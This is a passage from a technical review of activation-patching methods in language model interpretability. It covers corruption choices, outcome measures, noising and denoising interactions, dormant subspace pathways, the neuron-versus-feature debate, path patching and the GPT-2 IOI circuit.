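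Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched prompts in 2023, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as in the original causal tracing experiments. With matched prompts, such as a prompt about the Colosseum in place of one about the Eiffel Tower, this peak did not stand out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. So the sharp localisation of facts in the middle layers came partly from the noise, though Zhang and Nanda did not conclude that the original result was an illusion. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, matched prompts instead gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four.

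Their IOI experiments suggest why noise behaves differently. On clean prompts, the name movers place on average 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, they do the same for the new correct name. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovers only 49% of the lost logit difference after noise, compared with 104% after a swap. Noise seems to disrupt the model's mechanism as well as remove information. It also made one duplicate-token head appear harmful, although other evidence indicates that the head helps.

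In a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45, matched prompts and noise led to mostly different heads being identified. The heads found with matched prompts agreed fairly well with earlier work, but the results with noise were hard to interpret. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend matched prompts wherever they can be constructed.

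### Choosing the outcome measure

Let $r$ be the right answer, $w$ a chosen wrong one, $p$ the model's probabilities and $\ell$ its logits. The simplest measure is the probability $p(r)$. The ratio of two probabilities, which Vig and colleagues used for pronouns, is closely related to the logit difference:

$$\frac{p(r)}{p(w)} = e^{\,\ell_r - \ell_w}$$

For any single prompt, the two measures therefore rank patches in the same order. The rankings can differ when the measures are averaged over prompts, because a few prompts with very large ratios can dominate a mean.

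The logit difference suits transformers because it is nearly a linear function of the residual stream. A head that adds 2 to the right answer's logit changes the logit difference by 2 regardless of the starting point. The same addition can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The logit difference also cancels the effects of components that aren't specific to the task, such as a head that makes every name more likely.

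The logit difference can also mislead in a denoising run, where the model usually favours the wrong answer before patching. A patch that damages the model may make that answer less likely, which raises the logit difference without restoring the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two logits separately. They also recommend computing several measures, since this takes little extra work, and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree.

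Probability can miss components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the average probability of the original right name fell to 0.03, which left little room for patching a harmful head to lower it further. Probability missed one of the two heads known to push GPT-2 small towards the wrong name. When they used three different names instead, the probability fell to 0.0005 and this measure missed both heads. The logit difference detected both heads in each case.

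The outcome measure also affects where facts appear to be located. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of MLP layers at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. With matched prompts, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total by logit difference.

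Relative changes in probability can create a similar problem. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan's measure for arithmetic divides the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. With matched prompts this denominator is usually tiny, which magnifies the differences between layers. Zhang and Nanda found extremely sharp peaks with this measure and traced them mainly to the small denominator.

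KL divergence compares all of the model's next-token probabilities with those in the clean run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p) = \sum_t p_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(t)}{p(t)}$$

The sum covers every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It counts changes in either direction, including those unrelated to the task, but it doesn't require the model to be able to answer correctly. This made it useful in *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026), which studied a 781-million-parameter model with several parallel residual streams. Only 65 of 21,919 prompts about facts passed the paper's test of whether the model could answer correctly, too few for a measure based on right answers.

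### When noising and denoising agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by noising effect and again by denoising effect. They compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| **Subject-verb agreement** | 0.996 |
| **IOI, swapped names** | 0.919 |
| **Gender bias** | 0.603 |
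| **Number above the year ending** | 0.513 |
| **IOI, three different names** | 0.509 |

The two IOI rows use the same model and task, so the difference comes from the contrast. The correlation can be even lower in larger models. It falls to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium with three different names, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for the task with years.

The ranking changes even among the most important heads. A low rank correlation alone would not show this, because it gives heads with negligible effects as much weight as important ones and could in principle come from reordering heads that hardly matter. With three different names, head 6 in layer 8, an S-inhibition head, ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising. Two researchers who studied the same model on the same prompts could therefore publish very different lists of important heads.

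The two effects differ by the interaction, so the question is what makes the interaction large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a bound for a single head or MLP layer $M$. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between its outputs on the two inputs, and $\delta_B$ the difference in everything else in the residual stream at the point where $M$ adds its output. Let $\Psi$ give the outcome as a function of the stream at that point, and let $z'$ be the value of the stream on the counterfactual input. The four runs then correspond to the corners of a parallelogram:

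$$\text{interaction} = \big[\Psi(z' + \delta_B + \delta_M) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B)\big] - \big[\Psi(z' + \delta_M) - \Psi(z')\big]$$

The first bracket is the noising effect and the second is the denoising effect. Both measure the result of the same step, $\delta_M$, from different starting points. The results can differ only if the slope of $\Psi$ changes between the two, and second derivatives measure how quickly a slope changes. Integrating them over the parallelogram $P$ gives

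$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\big\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\big\|$$

where the last factor is the strongest curvature of $\Psi$ anywhere in $P$.

If the two prompts produce similar activations, both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are small, and their product is smaller still. Halving both cuts the bound to a quarter if the curvature stays the same, while the noising and denoising effects shrink by only about half. If the rest of the model is nearly linear between the four corners, the curvature is close to zero and the interaction is small even for very different prompts. The bound is an upper limit, so very different prompts allow a large interaction but don't guarantee one.

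Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects the interaction by gradually moving the inserted activation from its clean to its counterfactual value for six IOI heads. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also used the bound to explain why Vig and colleagues found almost no interaction for attention heads, since the prompts in that experiment differed by a single pronoun.

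However, similar wording does not reliably mean similar activations. The counterfactual prompts in the task with years also differ in only one token (the year's last two digits become 01), yet the rankings agree poorly.

The bound also reveals a problem with some benchmarks. Tracr compiles human-written programs into transformer weights. Because the program is known, researchers can use the compiled model to check whether a method finds the right components. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction (below 0.00001) for any component and any pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the inputs, such as when it compares two counts. A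 method that confuses noising with denoising could therefore score well on most of these programs and still fail on a trained language model.

### States the model never reaches by itself

Two corners of the parallelogram are states that the model reaches on real inputs. Patching creates the other two by combining the output of $M$ on one input with the rest of the stream on another. There may be no input that produces such a combination, so the model's response to it could reveal little about how the model normally works.

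In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that patching only some of the numbers in an activation can easily move it outside the region that natural activations occupy. Suppose that this region is a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They prove that, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, it contains some pair of points that can be combined in this way to give a point outside it.

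They also found such departures when they applied three common methods to trained models: adding the average difference between two classes of activation, replacing activations with approximations built from learned features, and patching learned directions within an activation. None of these experiments replaced the whole output of a head or layer, so they don't show how far ordinary patching moves a model from its natural states.

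Leaving the natural range is harmless if the next weight matrix maps the unnatural part of the activation to zero. To show how it can do harm, Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, whose values sum to a positive number for inputs of class A and to zero for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to class B activations makes the network output class A. But in one of the two cases they work through, the entire score comes from a unit that stays at zero for every natural input. The output seems to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis, even though the network produced it through a mechanism it doesn't use on natural inputs.

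In an extended version of this network, the same patched activation produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, including contexts that would not normally produce C. Ruling out such side effects would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

The proposed remedy is for methods that learn which directions to patch. It adds the counterfactual latent loss to the training objective, which penalises the distance between the patched activation and an average of natural activations. The average is taken only over inputs on which the variables of interest have the values that the patch should create. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this loss a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, training with a version of this loss alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007,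 and accuracy stayed above 99%.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence does not guarantee that hidden routes stay inactive, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. Their remedy also doesn't help with ordinary activation patching, where the two inputs fix the inserted values and there is nothing to train. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses the lack of a test by constructing cases where the misleading interventions are known, then scoring detectors on them. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, but Wu and colleagues questioned how common this is in practice.

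Experimenters can measure how unusual their patched activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this check for Google's Gemma 3. The patched activations pointed in almost the same direction as the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99), and their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the originals', about the range that occurs naturally between prompts. The interventions shifted activations similarly at other token positions but changed the model's stated confidence at only one. General disruption would be unlikely to produce such a specific result, although neither check rules out a hidden route at that position.

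## Ways of grouping activations

After choosing the two inputs and the outcome measure, an experimenter has to choose the mediator set. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so researchers use a few standard kinds.

Mueller and colleagues compare these groups by four criteria. A good group is sparse (it includes as little of the network as possible), general (it explains the behaviour on a wide range of inputs), selective (it explains little else) and faithful to what the original model does. Large groups tend to be general and quick to search but not selective, while small ones tend to be sparse and selective but take longer to search because there are far more of them. Groups that an algorithm has to learn may be unfaithful, because training can find something the model doesn't use.

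### Layers, positions and windows

Patching the whole residual stream at every position can't locate anything, because it always reproduces the total effect. Patching all the heads of one layer is more informative, because it replaces the attention block's output and leaves what was already in the stream unchanged. A large effect means the layer's attention moves information the behaviour depends on, but the effect could come from one head or from all of them.

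A small effect can also mislead, because heads in the same layer can have opposing effects. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains a head that copies the right name on the IOI task and another that makes the wrong name more likely. Patching the whole layer measures only their net effect. Mueller and colleagues recommend using layers mainly to narrow down a search, though they consider layers precise enough for some kinds of model editing.

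A head or MLP layer produces a separate output at every token, so the experimenter also has to choose which tokens to patch. In the IOI experiments of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda replaced each head's output at all positions at once. This catches heads wherever they act. For example, head 10 in layer 0, a duplicate-token head, acts at the second "John", so patching only the last token, where the name movers act, would miss it. However, patching all positions doesn't show which token matters, and if a component does different jobs at different tokens, the patch combines their effects. Some experiments patch a larger block and swap the states of whole entities in the prompt.

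Studies of factual recall often patch a window of adjacent layers, as Meng and colleagues did, and plot the joint effect at the middle layer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. For a window centred on layer 4, they added the separate effects of layers 2 to 6.

Patching a window of layers jointly gave a higher peak than summing the effects of patching each layer alone. On GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across all measures and corruptions, joint patching typically raised the peak by at least 20%. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

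A sharp peak in a plot of window-patching effects doesn't show that any layer near it has a large effect of its own. Zhang and Nanda suspect nonlinear effects, such as several layers completing a computation that none of them completes alone. Neighbouring windows also share most of their layers, which makes the curve look smooth even if the single-layer effects are not. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first, using windows only if those effects are small, and treating the result as a property of the whole window.

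### Neurons and directions

An experimenter can replace the values of chosen neurons in an MLP layer and leave the others unchanged. Each chosen neuron then adds a different multiple of its fixed output vector to the residual stream. A large change in the model's behaviour means that the behaviour depends on what those neurons add.

It is hard to establish what neurons represent because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. If the two inputs used for patching differ in more than one of these respects, the effect of patching the neuron doesn't show which difference mattered. Patching a larger set of neurons doesn't necessarily help.

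A popular explanation is superposition. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. The natural mediator is then the activation's coordinate along that direction. Let $h$ be the activation in the run being patched, $h'$ the same activation on the other input, and $v$ a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

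$$h + v\,v^\top (h' - h).$$

The product $v^\top(h' - h)$ is the difference between the coordinates of $h'$ and $h$ along $v$. Adding that multiple of $v$ to $h$ replaces its coordinate along $v$ with that of $h'$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. For example, if $h = (3, 1)$, $h' = (1, 5)$ and $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the patched activation is $(4, 2)$. Its entries sum to 6, as in $h'$, and differ by 2, as in $h$. The same method swaps a subspace of several dimensions when $v$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace.

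There are infinitely many directions, so nobody can test them all. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns one instead. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes, such as whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. They then collect pairs of inputs and work out what the model should output for one input if this variable alone took its value from the other. DAS rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps one or more of them between the two inputs, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to match the predicted outputs as closely as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed.

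If the learned swap also works on new inputs, intervening on the subspace controls the behaviour as the hypothesis predicts. This does not necessarily mean that the model stores the variable there.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion doesn't follow. A swap works only if the coordinate differs between the two inputs and changing it can affect the output. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts. One part may differ between the inputs but affect nothing later in the network. The other may be able to change the output but normally be dormant, with the same value on both inputs. Swapping along the sum of the two uses the difference in the disconnected part to activate the dormant one.

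They illustrate this with a network that returns its input. It maps $x$ to the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first hidden unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. On input 1, the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$. Patching in the values for input 5 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes them to $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit alone would also give 5, but the patch along $v$ leaves that unit unchanged.

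MLP layers can easily contain such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the neurons of layer 8, at the last token, that controls whether the model treats the right name as coming first or second, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP in the IOI task. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also learned a direction in the residual stream just after layer 8. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each swap removed. A share above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

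| What the experimenters swapped | Neurons of the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **The learned direction** | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| **The direction without its disconnected part** | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| **The whole activation** | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears along with the part that cannot influence the output. Swapping the whole activation even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects. (No part of the stream is strictly disconnected, so here the experimenters removed the part that the name movers' attention doesn't read.)

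Makelov and colleagues could even find an effective direction in the neurons after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so that the layer could not have learned anything about names. They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Learned directions made the model give the wrong answer, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

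They consider the residual stream safer because everything the model computes at a token position passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. The direction they learned there was also close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations meet this definition of an illusion, so the test can reject good ones. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

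The small network partly supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, after a suitable rotation of its hidden layer, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal, so the choice of coordinates determines which direction counts as real. But in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

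Swapping the subspace inside the MLP removes 46.7% of the logit difference, but replacing the whole MLP activation removes none of it. Either the swap activates a dormant route, or the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel out. In both cases, intervening on the subspace can control the behaviour even though the model doesn't normally rely on it. Anyone who claims that part of a component carries a variable should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole component.

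### Learned sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its basic form it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned. Each entry $f_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is present, and column $d_j$ of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. One way to patch a set $S$ of features is to use

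$$h + \sum_{j \in S} (f'_j - f_j)\, d_j,$$

with $f'$ computed from the other input. This formula keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$, at its original value. Unlike the swap along a single direction, it can also disturb the coordinates along other features' directions, because the dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions and they can't all be perpendicular.

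A large effect means that these features carry part of the difference between the inputs. A small effect is less conclusive, because the relevant information may be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately, not to find what later layers use. Someone also has to label the features, and Mueller and colleagues warn that these labels can both include too much and leave things out.

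They suggest starting with fine-grained learned units, such as sparse features, when researchers want to find out how a model does something but have no hypothesis yet, and using subspaces and methods like DAS to test an existing hypothesis. They prefer features to neurons partly because of evidence that it takes fewer features than neurons to account for a behaviour equally well.

### The 2026 debate about neurons

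Newer work disputes that comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went further and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems and weak tools. When he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He presents the general claim as a working hypothesis.

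A neuron can look polysemantic because researchers have mostly studied what activates it, not what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do.

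However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so each could be interpretable on its own. Mediation analysis needs to test such neurons in sets, because an experimenter who patches them one at a time could understand every one and still conclude that none matters much for the fact.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They measured sparsity, meaning how few neurons a model needs, in one model with expert layers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by 2.9%.

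inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. These figures concern prediction in general. The set behind one particular behaviour could be much smaller, but the trend gives little reason to expect neuron-level analysis to get easier as models grow.

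### Connections between components

The groups so far consist of activations, but path patching also allows groups of connections. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to measure how one attention head influences another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths from input to output.

Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

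$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input appears four times because there are four paths to the output. To patch paths separately, the experimenter gives each appearance its own copy of the input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

The last copy, $x_3$, affects the output only through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. Setting $x_3$ to the counterfactual input and the other three copies to the clean input isolates that path.

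Suppose $f_0$ returns its input unchanged and $f_1$ squares its input. Let the clean input be 1 and the counterfactual input 0. The normal output is $1 + 1 + (1 + 1)^2 = 6$. Changing only $x_3$ gives $1 + 1 + (1 + 0)^2 = 3$, so the path through both layers has an effect of 3. Replacing the output of $f_0$ everywhere gives $1 + 0 + (1 + 0)^2 = 2$, an effect of 4, because this also removes what $f_0$ adds directly to the output.

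In a full test, the procedure has these steps:

1. Write the model as a graph and choose the paths that supposedly produce the behaviour.
2. Give every path its own copy of the input.
3. Feed the clean input to the chosen paths and the same counterfactual input to all the others.
4. Measure how far the output moves from that of the clean run, and average over many pairs of inputs.
5. Divide this average by the one obtained when every path receives the counterfactual input, and subtract the result from 1.

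The final number, the proportion explained, is 100% if the chosen paths reproduce the original output exactly. In Pearl's terms, this noising experiment measures the path-specific effect of the paths left out of the hypothesis. This effect should be close to zero if the hypothesis is correct.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "Newport" was followed by "Folk" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Folk" more likely after the next "Newport". In the standard explanation, a head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the token that followed "Newport" last time and copy it. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths this explanation requires accounted for only 28.2% of the effect of two induction heads on the model's loss.

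Adding paths that carry information about neighbouring tokens raised the figure to 55.2%. Much of the remainder came from one of the heads also making earlier tokens more likely to recur, regardless of what came before them. With the paths for that effect included, the hypothesis explained 73.5%. Patching the two heads' whole outputs could not have separated these explanations, because they all involve the same two heads.

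A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that they are complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical components. Any majority explains 100% of it, since the others can't change the outcome. With five components, two researchers could propose sets of three sharing only one component, and both would get a perfect score.

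## Why a group's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects

The joint effect of a group rarely equals the sum of its members' separate effects. It can be larger. For example, if five components determine a behaviour by majority vote, patching any one of them changes nothing, but patching three together destroys the behaviour. Few groups in a real network are this extreme. The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum, and a group can even have a larger effect than a bigger group that contains it.

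### Gender bias in GPT-2

In 2020, Vig and colleagues compared separate and joint effects in five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For attention heads, they used prompts from the Winobias dataset, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The sentence should continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse, as the stereotype suggests, and with "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The counterfactual input changes "she" to "he". In each head, they replaced only the attention weights, which determine how much the head takes from each earlier word.

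The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts like "The nurse said that", made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. A neuron here is one number in the vector at the profession word, either in the embedding or after one of the layers.

Sets of heads were built either by taking the heads with the largest separate effects or by greedy selection, which starts with the best single head and keeps adding whichever head raises the joint effect most. On Winobias, ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and the first six that greedy selection chose were all in layers 4 and 5. Neurons were ranked only by their separate effects, because greedy selection would have taken too long. The top 4% matched the effect of all neurons, and more than half of these were in the embedding or the first layer.

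The other 134 heads may still matter individually. Many heads reduce the effect, so those left out may include some that raise it and others that lower it by about as much.

For heads, the sum of the separate effects was never more than 11.3% away from the joint effect. For neurons, the two were nowhere near each other:

| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Logarithm of (1 + joint effect) |
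|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 distilled** | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| **GPT-2 small** | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| **GPT-2 medium** | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| **GPT-2 large** | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| **GPT-2 XL** | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

The joint effect of all neurons must equal the total effect, because patching every activation at the profession word has the same effect on the rest of the model as replacing "nurse" with "man". Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons compound each other's effects.

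### Ratios multiply

Part of the gap between a group's effect and the sum of its members' effects comes from how effects are measured. An effect here is the relative change in a ratio of two probabilities. Suppose that ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.5, whatever the other neurons do. Each has a separate effect of 0.5, so the sum is 5. Patching all ten multiplies the ratio by $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$, a joint effect of about 57. If effects are instead measured as changes in the logarithm of the ratio, each neuron contributes $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$, and the joint effect equals the sum.

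The last column of the table allows a rough check on the real data. For a small effect $x$, $\ln(1+x)$ is about $x$, so if most neurons have small effects, the first column also approximates the sum of their logarithmic effects. For GPT-2 small, this sum is 4.0 and the joint effect is 4.7 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 112.3 on the original scale. The sum is now larger than the joint value for the distilled model, but still only about half of it for GPT-2 large and XL. The comparison is inexact because the figures are averages over prompts with very different ratios, but it suggests that much of the apparent synergy comes from the scale.

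The close agreement for heads may have a similar cause. The total effect on Winobias in GPT-2 small is only 0.25, and compounding small effects gives almost the same result as adding them. For example, two effects of 0.05 add up to 0.1 and compound to 0.1025 (1.05 × 1.05 − 1).

### Cross-interactions

The logit difference is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so it avoids this problem. If the joint effect still differs from the sum, the cause lies in the network.

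Let $Y(S)$ be the outcome when the model runs on the clean input while every component in $S$ takes its counterfactual value, so that $Y(\emptyset)$ is the ordinary clean outcome. Let $N$ stand for a noising effect. For two components $A$ and $B$, the decomposition by Vaidyanathan and colleagues is

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A,B\}) = N(A) + N(B) + X(A,B),$$

where $X$ is the cross-interaction:

$$X(A,B) = \big[Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\})\big] - \big[Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A\})\big].$$

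The first bracket is the noising effect of $A$ when $B$ already has its counterfactual value, and the second is the noising effect of $A$ when $B$ is intact. The cross-interaction is therefore how much patching one component changes the effect of the other. Swapping $A$ and $B$ gives the same number.

Some simple arrangements show how the terms add up:

| Arrangement of two heads | $N(A)$ | $N(B)$ | $X(A,B)$ | Joint effect |
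|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Redundant: either head suffices** | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| **In series: $B$ only passes on what $A$ outputs** | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Independent: their outputs add** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If two heads are redundant, patching either one alone leaves the behaviour intact, so their separate effects sum to zero. If head $A$ feeds head $B$ in series, patching either one destroys the behaviour, so their separate effects sum to twice the effect of patching both. This happens even without nonlinearity, such as when $B$ simply copies $A$, because a patched $B$ no longer responds to $A$.

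The same idea extends to a set $C$ of any size:

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} N(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} X(T), \qquad X(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R)$$

Each outcome $Y(R)$ for a set $R$ between the empty set and $C$ appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so only $Y(\emptyset)$ and $Y(C)$ remain. The formula is exact, but it has a term for every subset, which means about 67 million cross-interactions for a set of 26 heads. Looking only at pairs can miss the joint effect. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the output, all the separate effects and pairwise cross-interactions are zero, and the three-way term contains the whole joint effect.

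The signs of the cross-interaction are easy to confuse with those of the interaction for a single set, which is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. Redundancy makes the interaction negative and the cross-interaction positive. When a behaviour needs two parallel parts at once, the interaction is positive and the cross-interaction is negative. The signs differ because the interaction subtracts a component's effect when everything else is counterfactual from its effect when everything else is clean, while the cross-interaction subtracts in the opposite order.

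### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-studied example of these effects is the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. It contains 26 attention heads in seven groups. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they do the following:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous-token heads** | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
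| **Duplicate-token heads** | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| **Induction heads** | 4 | At the second "John", find the marked word, which also gives away the position of the first "John" |
| **S-inhibition heads** | 4 | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| **Name movers** | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
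| **Negative name movers** | 2 | At the last word, lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| **Backup name movers** | 8 | Take over part of the work when the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that change the logits directly, then for heads that change where the name mover heads attend, and then for heads that supply information to that second group. They found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position, and that the position signal mattered more.

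If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make its predictions worse. Adding a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two mentions of John reduced the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. An extra "John" in the added sentence had no such effect.

The experimenters discovered the backup name movers unexpectedly, while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of all three known name movers with averages over prompts with three different names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the right name. The experimenters selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence after this knockout as backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact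 model.

The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when everything else is knocked out, but, as with the majority vote, a circuit could pass this test while leaving out a redundant copy. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. The circuit and the full model performed similarly when they removed random heads or a whole group of heads. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two models' logit differences, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. The full model must therefore contain ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

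### A part with a larger effect than the whole

In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the knockouts on 1,000 pairs of prompts, taking the inserted values from a matching prompt with three different names instead of from an average. Patching the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The larger set had the smaller effect in 860 of the pairs.

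The effect of patching all 144 heads equals the total effect. Only attention heads carry information between positions, and both prompts end in the same word, so patching every head makes the activations at the last position match those in the counterfactual run. The circuit's noising effect is therefore 129% of the total effect, which is hard to interpret as a share.

The decomposition shows where the difference comes from. Patching only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, and the cross-interaction between the two sets is −2.52:

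$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 = 3.67,$$

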